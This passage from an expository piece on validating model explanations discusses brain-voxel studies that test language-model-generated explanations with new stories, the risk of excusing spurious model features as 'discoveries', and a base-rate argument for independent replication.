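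Of 51 voxels, 41 were more active during their own paragraph than during the others, compared with about half expected by chance. The average increase was 0.2 standard deviations, against an estimated maximum of 0.4 to 0.7 for most voxels, so the explanations captured only part of what drives these voxels.

Experts might reject an explanation that an experiment would support. In one study of three brain regions known to respond to places, the first explanations were so similar that each region responded to the stories written for all three. The team then searched for explanations whose stories would activate one region but not the other two. For the parahippocampal place area, the method proposed "unappetizing foods". Most neuroscientists would probably have rejected this as nonsense, yet the region responded to the new story more than the other two regions did (p < 0.001). This doesn't show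 that the region is specialized for food, because the result comes from one participant and food may stand in for something else in those passages.

The researchers also looked for unknown regions at the front of the brain in two of the participants. They started with more than 500 small candidate areas in each person and kept those with stable explanations. In one person, 47 of 73 areas responded as predicted (64%), but in the other only 21 of 128 did (16%). Some of the areas that did were in similar places in both people, including one that responded to descriptions of one person noticing another.

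When explanations failed, the team considered the possible causes, much as researchers would after a specialist's objection. The stories matched the explanations, and the models predicted a response to them, so the most likely cause was an error in how the models represented the brain. Explanations were more likely to succeed when two predictive models, built on different language models, ranked phrases in a similar order. Researchers can make that comparison before paying for a scan.

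Prior knowledge was still useful for deciding what to test next. The explanation for one voxel was "birthdays", but Antonello and colleagues doubt that anyone has a brain area devoted to birthdays. They think the voxel more plausibly responds to something broader, such as social gatherings. A story about a gathering with no birthday in it could test this. The laboratory experiments on heart-muscle genes and the grandmasters' lessons from AlphaZero also tested what followed from a finding instead of asking experts whether it sounded right.

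### "The model knows something new" as an excuse

A developer can answer any objection by saying that the model has discovered something specialists don't know. In the hypothetical two-hospital model, the heat map marks the corner of the film, which contains the hospital's label. If radiologists object, the developer could still claim that the corner contains a sign of pneumonia that medicine has overlooked.

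The quick tests rule out many such claims. If changing the relevant input doesn't change the prediction, the model isn't using the supposed discovery. For the remaining claims, the developer should state in advance what new data should show and what result would refute the claim. One testable prediction is that diabetic patients without special follow-up will also deteriorate less often.

One successful test may not be enough, because real discoveries are probably rare among rejected explanations. Suppose that 5 of 100 rejected explanations are discoveries, and that a test on new data confirms 80% of true patterns and 5% of false ones. It will confirm four discoveries and about five errors, so fewer than half of the confirmed findings will be real. If those findings go through a second, independent test with the same rates, about 93% of the ones that pass will be real. Testing at a second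 hospital with the same practices as the first would not be independent, because it would repeat the first hospital's errors.

Until the cause of the disagreement is known, the right response depends on who would bear the consequences of a mistake. A neuroscientist who follows up a strange explanation risks wasting a few hours of scanner time, so strangeness is a poor reason to drop it. A hospital that acts on one risks a patient's life, so it should treat the specialists' objection as a sign of a fault until evidence shows otherwise. The hospital should also record every rejected explanation, the tests that followed and the cause those tests suggested. After a few dozen cases, the developer and the specialists can use these records to estimate how often the model turns out to be right.
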